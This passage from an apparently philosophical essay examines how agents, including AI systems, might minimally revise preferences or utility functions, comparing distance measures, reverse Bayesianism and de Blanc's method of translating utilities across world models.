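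Bradley shows that this is the right way to revise when the agent's conditional preferences stay the same. This is a kind of minimal change, but it preserves only the preferences *within* each possibility. The diner still prefers a window table at the Afghan restaurant, whatever she now thinks of Afghan food compared with Chinese.

The formula therefore doesn't determine how she should rank the restaurants after she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. If *X* is "we eat at the Chinese restaurant", it reduces to *v*′(*X*) = *v*′(*X*). The new desirabilities have to be supplied as an input, and any of the three orderings that contain her new preference satisfies the formula. Grüne-Yanoff also reports a result of Bradley's that any change in probabilities and desirabilities fits the formula under some partition, so the formula by itself doesn't rule out any change.

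Bradley's paper sets aside changes of taste and covers only how preferences should respond to changes in belief, so this is not really a mistake in it. But the model cannot select among the diner's options without some measure of distance. Grüne-Yanoff tries adding reassignment distance and utility distance, the second of which Bradley had suggested. Reassignment distance excludes the ordering that reverses all three of the diner's comparisons, as Hansson's model does, but utility distance does not, because all three orderings are equally far from the old one by that measure.

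### Twelve ways to accept one new preference

With four alternatives, the three distances disagree more. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, with utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and then comes to prefer C to A. Twelve strict rankings contain this new preference. Grüne-Yanoff calculates their distances from the old ranking, assuming that the new utilities are evenly spaced too:

| New ordering, best first | Pairs reversed | Alternatives reassigned | Utility distance |
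|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B, D | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B, C, A, D | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C, B, A, D | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| B, C, D, A | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C, A, D, B | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| B, D, C, A | 4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| C, B, D, A | 4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| C, D, A, B | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| D, B, C, A | 5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| D, C, A, B | 5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| C, D, B, A | 5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| D, C, B, A | 6 | 3 | 0.8 |

(The utility distances here are averages per alternative rather than totals, which makes no difference to their order.)

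The rankings C, A, B, D and B, C, A, D are minimal changes by all three distances. B, C, D, A is minimal only by reassignment distance. The agent can reach it by moving only A, from the top to the bottom, but this reverses three comparisons. It also produces a large utility distance, because A drops three steps and each of the others rises one.

The ordering C, B, A, D is minimal only by utility distance. A and C swap places, each moving two steps, for a total of four. The two orderings that everyone accepts also total four. But C, B, A, D requires the agent to reassign two alternatives instead of one, and to reverse three comparisons because B was between A and C.

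Pairwise distance and evenly spaced utility distance are closely related. As *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) explains, Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that the total number of places moved is at least the number of reversed pairs and at most twice that number. The two distances can still disagree about which changes are smallest.

### Reasons for counting pairs

Grüne-Yanoff prefers pairwise distance. It makes finer distinctions, with five levels in the table where each of the other measures has three. The orderings it ranks as closest are also exactly those that both other measures rank as closest, and the one it ranks as furthest away is the one that both rank as furthest away.

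The distances no longer agree on which orderings are closest if the agent instead comes to prefer D to A. At least three comparisons must then change, and three orderings change only three: D, A, B, C; B, C, D, A; and B, D, A, C. The first two are also minimal under the other two distances. The third is minimal under pairwise distance but not under reassignment distance, because it requires the agent to reassign two alternatives.

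Grüne-Yanoff also argues that comparing pairs is more natural, and that the effort of revising preferences depends on the number of changed comparisons. This effort is one of his reasons for being conservative about revising them. But it depends on how people store their preferences. If the customer remembers a score for each of the 23 dishes and works out comparisons when she needs them, she can demote her favourite by changing one score. The 22 reversals would take 22 separate changes only if she stored all 253 comparisons separately, which seems unlikely. She would also naturally describe the change as having gone off one dish.

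Some comparisons are also much harder to reverse than others. Grüne-Yanoff's examples of preferences that are hard to give up include addictions. A smoker would probably find it easier to reverse a hundred preferences between films than to start preferring an evening without cigarettes. If the reason to make small changes is that large ones are difficult, the agent should weight each comparison by how hard it is to reverse instead of counting them all equally.

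### Utilities have no natural zero or unit

Utility distance seems better suited to this, since it can account for the strength of preferences. But we cannot just subtract one set of utilities from another. Utilities of 0, 6 and 10 for weekends at home, in the hills and by the sea represent the same preferences as 32, 42.8 and 50, yet the differences between the two sets add up to 108.8. By contrast, utilities of 0, 0.06 and 0.1 differ by only 0.32 in total from 0, −0.06 and −0.1, which represent exactly the opposite preferences.

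*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about *reward functions*, which specify how much reward an AI system receives for each step it takes. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant can put it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks behaviours. A reward function and its opposite can be arbitrarily close if all the rewards are small enough.

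Dividing by the average, as Grüne-Yanoff does, makes the distance independent of the choice of unit but not, as he says, of the choice of zero. Adding 100 to each of the four utilities, so that they were 104, 103, 102 and 101 instead of 4, 3, 2 and 1, would have reduced the distance to C, B, A, D from 0.4 to less than 0.01. The division is also impossible when the average is zero. Bradley notes that decision theorists usually give a tautology a desirability of zero, because learning that it is true is no news. A tautology's desirability is also the average over all the possibilities, so if the alternatives are equally likely, their average is zero.

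We could avoid both difficulties by subtracting the average from every utility and dividing by the gap between the best alternative and the worst. But the result would still depend on our choice to line up the averages. When A falls to the bottom in B, C, D, A, the agent's preferences do not determine whether A became worse or everything else became better. With the averages lined up, A falls three steps and the others rise one step each, for a total of six. If we line up the utilities of B, C and D instead, only A moves, the total is four, and B, C, D, A ties with C, B, A, D after all.

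*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) uses a distance that ignores any constant added to all the rewards in the same context. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) includes raw differences between reward functions among its measures of error, which makes sense only if something else has already fixed the scale of the rewards. *Value Drifts* (2025) defines value drift in language models as the change in the probability that a model takes each of three stances on a topic. This is easier to measure because probabilities have a natural zero and unit, so we can subtract them.

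### Which comparisons matter

Pairwise distance counts reversed comparisons without weighting them by importance. Suppose a man used to prefer ruining his coat to letting a stranger drown, but would now rather let the stranger drown. That change reverses one comparison, while turning his ranking of ten brands of tea upside down would reverse 45. Pairwise distance therefore treats the change about the stranger as much smaller, though it is more important. Utility distance would do better if his utilities for the teas were nearly equal and those for ruining the coat and letting the stranger drown were far apart.

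The position of a comparison in an ordering can matter as well. In *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2022) compare two changes to a ranking of five alternatives, one that swaps the best two and one that swaps the worst two. Each reverses a single comparison. But swapping the best two changes the agent's choice in eight of the 26 possible menus of two or more alternatives, whereas swapping the worst two changes it in only one.

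They propose a distance based on these choices. For each menu, we list the alternatives that the agent might choose before the change and those she might choose after it, and count the ones that appear on only one list. The distance is the sum of these counts over all the menus. The diner's two sensible orderings are each at a distance of 6 from her original ordering, and the one that reverses everything is at 8. Amnesic revision, which tied with the sensible orderings by Hansson's measure, keeps only her new preference for Chinese over Afghan and is at 7. For instance, she would once have chosen the Afghan restaurant from all three, but after amnesic revision she might choose either of the others, so this menu adds 3 to the distance. This result depends on counting everything that an undecided agent might choose as part of the change.

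Nishimura and Ok also allow some alternatives to have more weight than others. In their example, swapping the worst two alternatives is a larger change than swapping the best two only if the worst two have more than eight times the weight of the best two. The formula does not provide the weights, though, so an agent revising her own values faces the earlier regress about how to rank them.

Some menus are also much more common than others. Baldiga and Green (2010), in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, define the distance between two orderings as the probability that they lead to different choices from a randomly selected menu. If every menu is a pair, and all pairs are equally likely, this is pairwise distance divided by the total number of pairs. If every alternative is always available, only the top one matters. For example, if a restaurant never runs out of anything, a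 customer could reverse all 231 comparisons among the 22 dishes below her favourite, and the distance between her old and new orderings would be zero. Swapping her favourite with the dish just below it would produce the largest possible distance, which is 1.

This is a good measure of how often a change will affect what someone does, but it is less convincing as a measure of how much her values have changed. If the Chinese restaurant closed for good, the diner's new taste for its food would count as a smaller change, even though she liked the food just as much. The man with the coat may never walk past anyone drowning, so the probability that he will act on his new preference is close to zero.

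### What the change would cost

Another measure is how bad the agent's new choices would be by her old standards. Suppose she is almost indifferent between living in Lisbon and Porto, with utilities of 7.01 and 7.00 on a scale where most cities get 3 or 4. A tiny change in these utilities could make her move to Porto and lead an entirely different life, but by her old standards she would lose almost nothing.

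For the four closest orderings in the earlier example, we can count the menus that lead to a different choice, and find the most that the agent could lose by choosing one alternative over another, according to her old utilities:

| New ordering | Menus with a different choice (out of 11) | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, B, D | 6 | 2 |
| B, C, A, D | 6 | 2 |
| C, B, A, D | 8 | 2 |
| B, C, D, A | 7 | 3 |

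These measures, like the earlier distances, differ on whether C, B, A, D or B, C, D, A is the larger change. The first ordering changes more choices, but only the second makes the agent choose the worst alternative over the best.

Skalse and colleagues develop the idea of measuring losses for AI systems that make a series of decisions. A *policy* specifies how the system acts in each situation. Their method compares two reward functions by first removing differences that cannot affect how the functions rank policies, such as a reward that one function gives early and deducts later. It then rescales both functions to the same size and measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies the same way.

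Suppose the system replaces one policy with another that the new function ranks at least as high. Skalse and colleagues prove that the resulting loss according to the old function, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times this distance. They also prove that some such replacement always causes a loss of at least another constant times the distance. In a test with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a version of their measure had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual losses, compared with 0.778 for an earlier measure called EPIC.

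They describe this as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between reward functions, because any two measures with both properties can differ only by constant factors. This is enough to guarantee that a small distance means a small loss, but not enough for minimal change, which requires knowing exactly which of the available changes is smallest. Two measures can stay within a constant factor of each other and still disagree about that, as pairwise distance and the number of places moved can.

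The distance also depends on how the environment responds to the agent's actions. Two reward functions that differ only in how they score outcomes near deep water could be far apart for an agent on a coast but equivalent for one in a desert. If an agent's model of the world changes, the distances between the values it could adopt may change too.

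## What an ontology shift does to minimal change

The earlier distances and the models of revision and contraction all compare an old value with a new one over the same alternatives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, theorists assume that every preference relation ranges over a specified set of things, since its formal structure would otherwise be too indeterminate. An ontology shift changes that set. The naturalist's old ordering has two alternatives, survival and extinction, and her new one has four, so there may be no pair that both orderings rank.

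We can still measure the change as Hansson does, by counting the comparisons that appear in one ordering but not the other, but the result is odd. If all four outcomes are new, every preference the naturalist forms about them makes the change larger. The smallest change is therefore for her to keep preferring the survival of "the spotted frog" to its extinction, and to form no preferences about the outcomes she now thinks possible.

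One could try to keep the old methods by starting with a set of alternatives that already includes everything the agent might discover. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, note that several existing models need something like this, because they can reorder a set of outcomes but not add to it. The modeler must then know all the possibilities in advance, even if the agent does not. This does not help someone revising her own values, because she cannot consult a ranking of things she has never thought of.

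### The missing Success condition

The Success postulate requires someone revising her beliefs to accept the new information, so she cannot leave everything as it was. Similarly, the diner's change of taste required her new ordering to put the Chinese restaurant above the Afghan one. The naturalist also has to believe what the geneticists found, but their discovery does not include a preference, so it does not require her to change her utility function. The smallest change is therefore to leave the function alone, with 1 for "the spotted frog survives" and 0 for "the spotted frog goes extinct".

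She may then be unable to use her old function to decide what to do. Suppose she can treat either the pond or the rest of the valley for the fungus, but not both, and the species in the untreated area will die out. The function assigns no number to either result, so she cannot use it to compare the two plans.

She needs another condition to replace Success. It could require her new function to assign a utility to every outcome that might affect her choices. But a function that assigns all these outcomes the same utility would meet this condition and leave her indifferent between all her plans. We could rule that out by also requiring the new function to agree with the old one wherever the old terms clearly apply, but this would not help her choose among her four original repairs, because they all meet that requirement.

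An ontology shift may be easier to handle for a machine, which was designed for a purpose, than for the naturalist, who has no designer to appeal to. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, describes the aim as making sure that a system's goals still produce the intended results after its model of the world changes. The designers' intentions would then take the place of Success, but the designers may have had no relevant intentions. In one of Pärnpuu's examples, a program that analyses genes might learn that genes have more fundamental parts, which its programmers knew nothing about.

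### Five kinds of shift

Pärnpuu argues that ontology shifts pose several different problems, which may need different solutions. For minimal change, the main question is what happens to the alternatives:

- *Refinement* splits one alternative into several.
- *Identification* shows that two apparent alternatives are the same thing.
- *Addition* introduces an alternative that the agent had not considered.
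- *Elimination* removes an alternative because there is no such thing.
- *Cross-classification* replaces the old categories with new ones that overlap them.

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, covers most of these in a single framework. He assumes a set of objective outcomes and models each alternative the agent is aware of as a group of these outcomes. Refinement divides a group, addition brings in outcomes that belonged to no group, and cross-classification regroups the outcomes. The framework cannot represent identification, because an objective outcome cannot belong to two of the agent's alternatives at once.

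### Refinement

Suppose a wine drinker values a bottle from a certain vineyard at 10. She then learns that the vineyard sells equal numbers of two different wines under the same label, distinguishable only by a small mark on the foil. How much should she value each wine?

It seems conservative for her to go on valuing a bottle at 10 if she hasn't looked at the foil. That value is the average of the values of the two wines, so those must average 10. They could be 10 and 10, 20 and 0, or 1,010 and −990. In each case she keeps all her old preferences about buying bottles without looking. The assignments differ only on choices she could not have made before, such as whether to pay extra for a bottle with the mark.

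Her old utility function gave a value only to a bottle that might be either wine. This does not show that 10 and 10 is a smaller change than 20 and 0. To say that the first leaves each wine's value the same and the second changes each by 10 is to assume that each wine was already worth 10 to her.

A better argument for 10 and 10 is that only equal values keep an unexamined bottle worth 10 whatever the proportions of the two wines. Suppose the vineyard later cuts the first wine to a quarter of its total output. With values of 20 and 0, an unexamined bottle is then worth only 5, while with 10 and 10 it is still worth 10. This makes equal values the safest way to ignore the new distinction. But she may have good reason not to ignore it, since a change in the proportions ought to matter to her if she likes one of the wines more.

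The naturalist could also try to ignore the distinction between the two species by giving each new outcome the value of the old outcome that contained it. But if only one species survives, it is unclear which old outcome contained that result, because that depends on how she worded her old goal.

### Identification

A traveller has read several novels set in Lemberg and would love to see it. A colleague once mentioned a city called Lviv, which sounded dull. She values a visit to Lemberg at 10 and a visit to Lviv at 2. Then she learns that they are the same city.

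Unlike refinement, identification gives revision an input. Once she discovers that Lemberg and Lviv are the same city, she can no longer prefer visiting Lemberg to visiting Lviv and must become indifferent between them. Suppose a visit to Kraków is worth 7 to her. She preferred Lemberg to Kraków and Kraków to Lviv, and she must now give up at least one of these preferences. This is an ordinary revision problem, and counting reversals produces a tie.

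Utilities might break the tie. If a visit to the one city is now worth *x*, the total change is |10 − *x*| + |*x* − 2|. This is 8 for every *x* from 2 to 10, so minimizing it excludes only values outside that range. If we square the two changes before adding them, the total is smallest when *x* is 6, where it is 32, compared with 64 when *x* is 2 or 10. The traveller would then prefer Kraków. Squaring the changes therefore settles a question that absolute change leaves open, but her old values give her no reason to square them.

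She might also object that 6 gives too much weight to one remark by a colleague. If she gives her old value for Lemberg nine times as much weight as her old value for Lviv, minimizing squared change gives 9.2 and minimizing absolute change gives 10, so the city now ranks above Kraków on both measures. But the weights serve the same purpose as an entrenchment ordering, and she needs some reason for choosing them.

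### Elimination and addition

Hansson's model includes two operations that change the set of alternatives under consideration. *Subtraction* removes an alternative, and *addition* adds a new one.

Subtraction looks like the easiest case for minimal change. Suppose the diner who prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese removes the Bangladeshi restaurant from her list. She can keep her preference for Afghan over Chinese and has to give up only the comparisons that involve the Bangladeshi restaurant. Removing an alternative cannot create a cycle among the others, so she has no further choices to make.

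The result is less satisfactory if the missing alternative was the one that mattered. Pärnpuu gives the example of a system whose goal is to find the sister of someone who has no sister. If finding her is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0, subtraction leaves only outcomes worth 0. The system keeps every preference it could, but it has no reason to do anything. A person in this position might look for the purpose behind the goal, but an ordering of alternatives doesn't record purposes.

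Subtraction can also preserve too much. Pärnpuu imagines a devout Christian who stops believing in God and has to reconsider her goals. She might keep helping the poor and justify it by the common good instead of the Bible. Removing God from her ontology does not remove churches, so subtraction would also preserve her preference for church over a morning in bed, even if she had only gone for God's sake. As with the repeal of a law, she needs to know which of her preferences depended on her belief in God.

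Addition has a different problem. If an Ethiopian restaurant opens, the diner can put it in any of four places in her ranking of the original three, or in any of seven if she allows ties, and still keep all her old preferences. Leaving it unranked adds the fewest preferences, but then she still won't know whether to go there. Minimal change determines only what happens to her old preferences, so she has to get the new ones some other way, perhaps by trying the restaurant.

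### The turmeric example

Even the advice to keep the old preferences can be wrong. Cadilhac and colleagues describe a woman who has never heard of turmeric and prefers any meal of fish to any meal of soup. She then has a delicious soup, learns that it contains turmeric, and takes an immediate liking to the spice. She thinks that turmeric goes well with soup but not with fish, and now prefers soup with turmeric to any fish. Cadilhac and colleagues conclude that she has revised her old preferences and not merely extended them.

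Their model represents her preferences with a *CP-net*, a network that lists what she prefers about each feature of a meal and shows which of these preferences depend on other features. The discovery changes it as follows:

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | Coffee over tea | Coffee over tea |
| Turmeric | (not in the network) | Turmeric over no turmeric |
| Main dish | Fish over soup | With turmeric, soup over fish; without it, fish over soup |

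If she had discovered chocolate instead, and her liking for it did not depend on the rest of the meal, neither of her old preferences would have changed.

In this model, when a new preference conflicts with old ones, the agent changes as few entries in the network as possible. If there is a tie, the agent changes preferences that depend on others before the ones they depend on, so the structure of the network provides a kind of entrenchment ordering. If there is still a tie, the agent keeps only what the tied revisions have in common. This can lead to amnesia. Cadilhac and colleagues consider an agent who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, and then comes to prefer *c* to *a*, as the diner did with her restaurants. All three preferences concern a single feature, so the structure of the network doesn't break the tie, and only the new preference remains.

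The model has its own Success postulate, which the woman can satisfy because she has tasted the soup. If she had only read about turmeric in a botany book, she would have a new feature in her network but no preference about it. When Cadilhac and colleagues need to predict what an agent will do, they assume the agent is indifferent wherever a preference is missing, which is like valuing both wines at 10. The model shows how a new preference about a discovery should affect the old ones, but a discovery may come without one.

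Whether turmeric overturned the woman's old preference also depends on what that preference covered. If she preferred fish to all soups, including ones she had never imagined, then it did. But perhaps she preferred fish only to the kinds of soup she knew, none of which contained turmeric. In that case she still has her old preference and has added a new dish that she ranks above fish. Her new network is the same either way, so it doesn't show whether she changed her mind.

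### Cross-classification

Suppose a hospital director classifies illnesses by their symptoms. Curing a fever is worth 10 to the director, curing a rash is worth 2, and leaving a patient ill is worth 0. Researchers then discover that two germs cause all these illnesses, and the hospital starts to classify its patients by germ:

| | Fevers | Rashes |
|---|---|---|
| First germ | 75 | 25 |
| Second germ | 25 | 75 |

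The director could give each germ the average value of curing the patients who have it. Curing the first is then worth 8 and curing the second is worth 4. But with these values, curing a fever is worth only 7 on average, because three quarters of the fevers come from the first germ and one quarter from the second.

Alternatively, the director could require that curing a fever still be worth 10 on average, and curing a rash 2. This requirement also has exactly one solution, in which curing the first germ is worth 14 and curing the second is worth −2. The solution preserves the old values, but it implies that patients with the second germ are better left ill.

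In the wine example, values of 10 and 10 met both requirements because each wine fell entirely within the old category. When categories overlap, the requirements can conflict. The director could avoid the conflict by continuing to record symptoms as well as germs, which would turn the shift into a refinement. This is possible only if the new ontology can still represent the old categories.

### Reverse Bayesianism

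Economists and philosophers have studied a similar problem about belief, namely how an agent's probabilities should change when she becomes aware of new possibilities. The best-known answer is Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010). They define a possible state of the world by the consequence each available act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine. If she discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because each old state splits in two. One of their examples is Columbus, who could not have included the discovery of a new continent among the possible results of his voyage.

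Their rule is that the agent should keep the ratios between her old probabilities. Suppose the naturalist thinks that the main threat to the frog must be either herons or the fungus, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. She then realizes it might be pesticide, and gives this a probability of 0.2. She should lower the others to 0.6 and 0.2, so that herons are still three times as likely as the fungus. The rule is called "reverse Bayesianism" because it keeps these ratios when an agent adds possibilities, as ordinary Bayesian updating does when she rules some out.

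Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rational agents need not always follow this rule. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you she had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests they might be planning a surprise party for you, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to their just being good friends, so the ratio between two of your old probabilities has changed.

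Refinement can have the same effect. Your local cinema is showing a film in a foreign language, and you are wondering whether it is a thriller or a comedy. You then realise that the language could be easy or difficult. You think the owner is rather simple-minded, so it is probably easy. You also associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before. A defender of the rule could say that you first become aware of the distinction, which leaves the probability ratios unchanged, and then learn something about the film. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing would prompt the second step.

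They conclude that there is no general notion of conservative change when awareness grows, because we cannot clearly separate the beliefs that a new possibility affects from those it does not. They still think an agent should keep the ratio between two old probabilities if the new possibility is irrelevant to how the two compare. So the agent needs to judge what is relevant before she can apply the rule.

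Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, shows that a formal version of this restriction fails too. She compares two cases:

- You are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower, and think it equally likely to be either of them. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.
- You are about to see the toss of a fair coin, and believe that the tails side shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins of this kind show Stonehenge instead.

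In the first case, it seems reasonable to keep treating Bob and the landlord as equally likely. If you give the other tenant a probability of 0.2, Bob and the landlord get 0.4 each, and the chance that the singer is a tenant rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If you treated the coin the same way, you would conclude that a fair coin is more likely to land tails because the tails side has two possible designs. Heads and tails should instead stay at 0.5 each, and the probability given to Stonehenge should be subtracted from the lion's.

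The two cases have the same formal structure, in which you start with two equally likely possibilities and one turns out to be a special case of something broader. A rule that uses only your old probabilities therefore cannot give the right answer in both. Mahtani thinks the cases differ in the attitudes you already had towards the possibilities you were not consciously considering. For example, you would be astonished to meet another tenant if you had often stayed in the flat, but not if this were your first visit. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson also defends a more orthodox approach, on which becoming aware of new possibilities always consists in making finer distinctions.

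### Is there a counterpart for values?

Reverse Bayesianism does not extend directly to values. Karni and Vierø assume that an agent ranks gambles over known consequences the same way whichever acts she is considering. They therefore hold her values for those consequences fixed while working out how her beliefs should change. Their theory does not cover an agent whose old consequences have disappeared.

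We also can't just replace probabilities with utilities in the rule, because the ratio between two utilities depends on the arbitrary choice of zero. Ratios of differences between utilities are the same on any scale. If weekends at home, in the hills and by the sea have utilities of 0, 6 and 10, choosing the hills over home gains 60% as much utility as choosing the sea over home.

Dietrich proposes a rule that preserves these ratios. When an agent's awareness changes, the utilities of the outcomes she still recognises may change only from *u* to *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive. If she discovers the lakes, she can give them any utility, but the utility of the hills must still be 60% of the way from that of home to that of the sea. Dietrich shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy six axioms will follow this rule and also keep the ratios between the probabilities of events she still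 recognises.

This rule is a counterpart to reverse Bayesianism, but it applies only to alternatives that remain after the shift. If just two remain, it requires only that the agent rank them in the same order as before. The naturalist might count "both species survive" and "neither survives" as her two old outcomes. The rule then requires her to prefer the first, which excludes none of the four repairs. It doesn't help the hospital director, because neither of the old categories remains.

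The rule also faces counterexamples like the one about the cinema. Suppose someone values eggs more than beans and less than steak, and has never thought about how hens live. Once she distinguishes between eggs from caged hens and eggs from free-range hens, she may value an unlabelled egg less than she used to, perhaps even less than beans. All her old alternatives remain, but ranking them differently does not seem irrational.

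Values also have a version of Mahtani's problem. Suppose the wine drinker has unknowingly drunk both wines for years, and a bottle was worth 10 to her on average. She now tastes them separately and values the marked one at 16. If her tastes have not changed, the other should be worth 4. Now suppose the woman who discovered turmeric valued soup at 4 and now values soup with turmeric at 9. If half of all soups contain turmeric, keeping the average at 4 would make plain soup worth −1, which is absurd because plain soup is the only kind she knew. She should keep plain soup at 4 and let the average rise to 6.5.

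In both cases an old alternative splits into two equally common kinds, and the agent learns that she likes one of them more than she liked the whole. The wine drinker should keep the value of the whole, and the other woman should keep the value of the part she already knew. We can tell which value each should keep only because we know what she had been tasting, since their old utilities do not show it.

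The naturalist's history is less helpful than the wine drinker's. She looked after both species for twenty years, much as the wine drinker drank both wines. But her old value was for the survival of a species, and she never saw one of the two survive while the other died out, which is the only kind of outcome on which her four repairs differ.

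## Translating a utility function between models

The outcomes in the naturalist's old and new models may have nothing in common, but both models predict what she will see. De Blanc's 2011 paper uses these predictions to find the old state that each new state most resembles. The new state then gets that old state's utility.

### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc considers *finite state models*. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a signal from its sensors. The new state depends on the action and the previous state, and the signal depends only on the new state. Both can involve chance, and the agent never observes the states directly. A model consists of two kinds of table:

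- *Tˣ*, one for each action *x*, gives the probabilities of where *x* leads from each state.
- *A* gives the probabilities of each signal in each state.

The agent has an old model, *O*₀, with a utility function *U* on its states, and a new model, *O*₁, which it now thinks is more accurate. Both models have the same actions and signals.

To translate *U*, the agent needs a map φ from the new states to the old ones. A new state can correspond to a mixture of old states, such as half of one and half of another. Its utility is the average of those old states' utilities, weighted by their shares in the mixture. A second map, φ⁻¹, goes from the old states to the new ones, though it need not exactly reverse φ.

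With good maps, the agent can use either model to approximate the other's predictions. To predict what an action will do in the new model, the agent could translate its current state into the old model, make the prediction there, and translate the result back. This gives φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ, which should be close to *T*₁ˣ. Given the translated state, the old model should also predict nearly the same signals as the new one, so *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁. Both conditions should also hold with the models swapped.

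De Blanc measures closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If *P* gives the true probabilities and *Q* approximates them, the divergence is

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) log₂ [*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*)]

where the sum covers every possible outcome *i*. If something is certain to happen and the approximation gives it a probability of ½, the divergence is 1 bit. At ¼ it is 2 bits, and at 0 it is infinite. For two tables, we add up the divergences for all the states. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

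Σ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

where the sums cover all the actions. (The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two signal terms, which does not fit the sizes of the tables. This version follows its description in words.)

### The corridor

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk through an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

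De Blanc searched for the best maps by *hill climbing*, starting from random values and making small improvements until no more were possible. Different starts led to different results, and the best of ten runs gave the map below. The last column shows an extra case in which the agent had valued the old squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| New square | Old square it corresponds to | New utility | New utility in the extra case |
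|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should therefore go to the right end, as expected. In the extra case, the old squares were evenly spaced in value, but the new ones are not, because each step is worth 1 at the ends of the corridor and ½ in the middle.

The maps are not perfect, because five squares do not fit into four. Suppose the agent is on the middle square and moves right, which takes it to square 4. If it predicts this move by way of the old model, it gives square 4 a probability of 0.36, square 5 a probability of 0.50 and square 3 a probability of 0.14. This error adds about 1.5 bits to the total.

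### What the procedure minimises

This is a minimal-change rule in the sense that it minimizes the disagreement between the two models' predictions. But *U* does not appear in the formula, so an agent that wanted to stand at the left end would use the same maps. The procedure matches the states and then transfers the utilities, and it does not measure how much the agent's values have changed.

The procedure does at least give every new state a utility, which the naturalist's old function could not do. Suppose her only signal is whether she sees spotted frogs anywhere in the valley. She would see them if either or both species survived, so the procedure matches all three of those outcomes with "the spotted frog survives", and she should want spotted frogs of either sort. Now suppose she looks only in the pond, where only the pond species lives. If that species died out and the common one survived,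 she would see no frogs, so the procedure matches this outcome with extinction, and she should care only about the pond species. Which species she ends up valuing therefore depends on where she looks for frogs.

### Swapping two states

The procedure can also reverse an agent's values. Suppose a machine can press a button that toggles a lamp. The lamp is in a sealed box, and the machine has no light sensor. The machine assigns a utility of 1 to the lamp being on and 0 to it being off. It then adopts a new model that describes the wiring with two states, J and K. Pressing the button always switches between them.

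| Map | Total divergence | Utility of J | Utility of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| J is "on", K is "off" | 0 bits | 1 | 0 |
| J is "off", K is "on" | 0 bits | 0 | 1 |
| Each is half "on" and half "off" | 4 bits | ½ | ½ |

The first two maps both reproduce the effect of the button perfectly. If the lamp is in fact lit in state J, the second map makes the machine want it off. Hill climbing could end at either map, depending on where it started.

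De Blanc's requirements for φ do not exclude the swap. One is that only the structure of the models should matter, not the states' labels. Another is that if the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match them exactly, which both maps do. The machine could even swap the states when its new model is identical to the old one, reversing its values without having learned anything. In AGM theory, by contrast, an agent who learns something she already believes changes nothing. We could require an agent with an unchanged model to keep its utilities, but the problem would return as soon as the machine learned that the button fails one time in a hundred.

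The corridor avoids this problem because its two ends look different and "right" always leads towards the same one. A light sensor would help the machine in the same way. Knowing where the new model came from could also help. Pärnpuu points out that moving between theories is straightforward when *bridge laws* connect their terms, as in the molecular theory of heat. An electrician could tell the machine that the lamp is lit in state J. The geneticists can tell the naturalist which frogs belong to which species, but not whether the survival of just one species counts as the survival of "the spotted frog".

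### States that behave alike

A different problem arises when an agent values two old states differently although they behave the same way. Suppose a robot looks after a church, and its model distinguishes holy water from ordinary water. The two look the same and respond identically to everything the robot can do, but the robot values holy water at 1 and ordinary water at 0. It can wait, which leaves the water as it is, or bless the water, which makes it holy. Its new model has only one kind of water.

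The new state must correspond to some mixture of the old ones, with a share *p* of holy water. Every value of *p* predicts the robot's observations perfectly. Only four terms in the formula depend on *p*. They compare the old model's transitions with the new model's, one for each combination of an action and a starting state. The water ends up holy in three of these combinations and ordinary in the fourth. The total divergence is therefore −3 log₂ *p* − log₂(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is ¾, so water is now worth ¾.

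If the robot could bless water in either Latin or English, and its model listed these as separate actions, five of the six cases would end in holy water, so water would be worth ⅚. A robot that valued wine at 0.8 would then prefer water, whereas with only one blessing it would prefer wine. This change in preference seems to have nothing to do with what the robot cares about.

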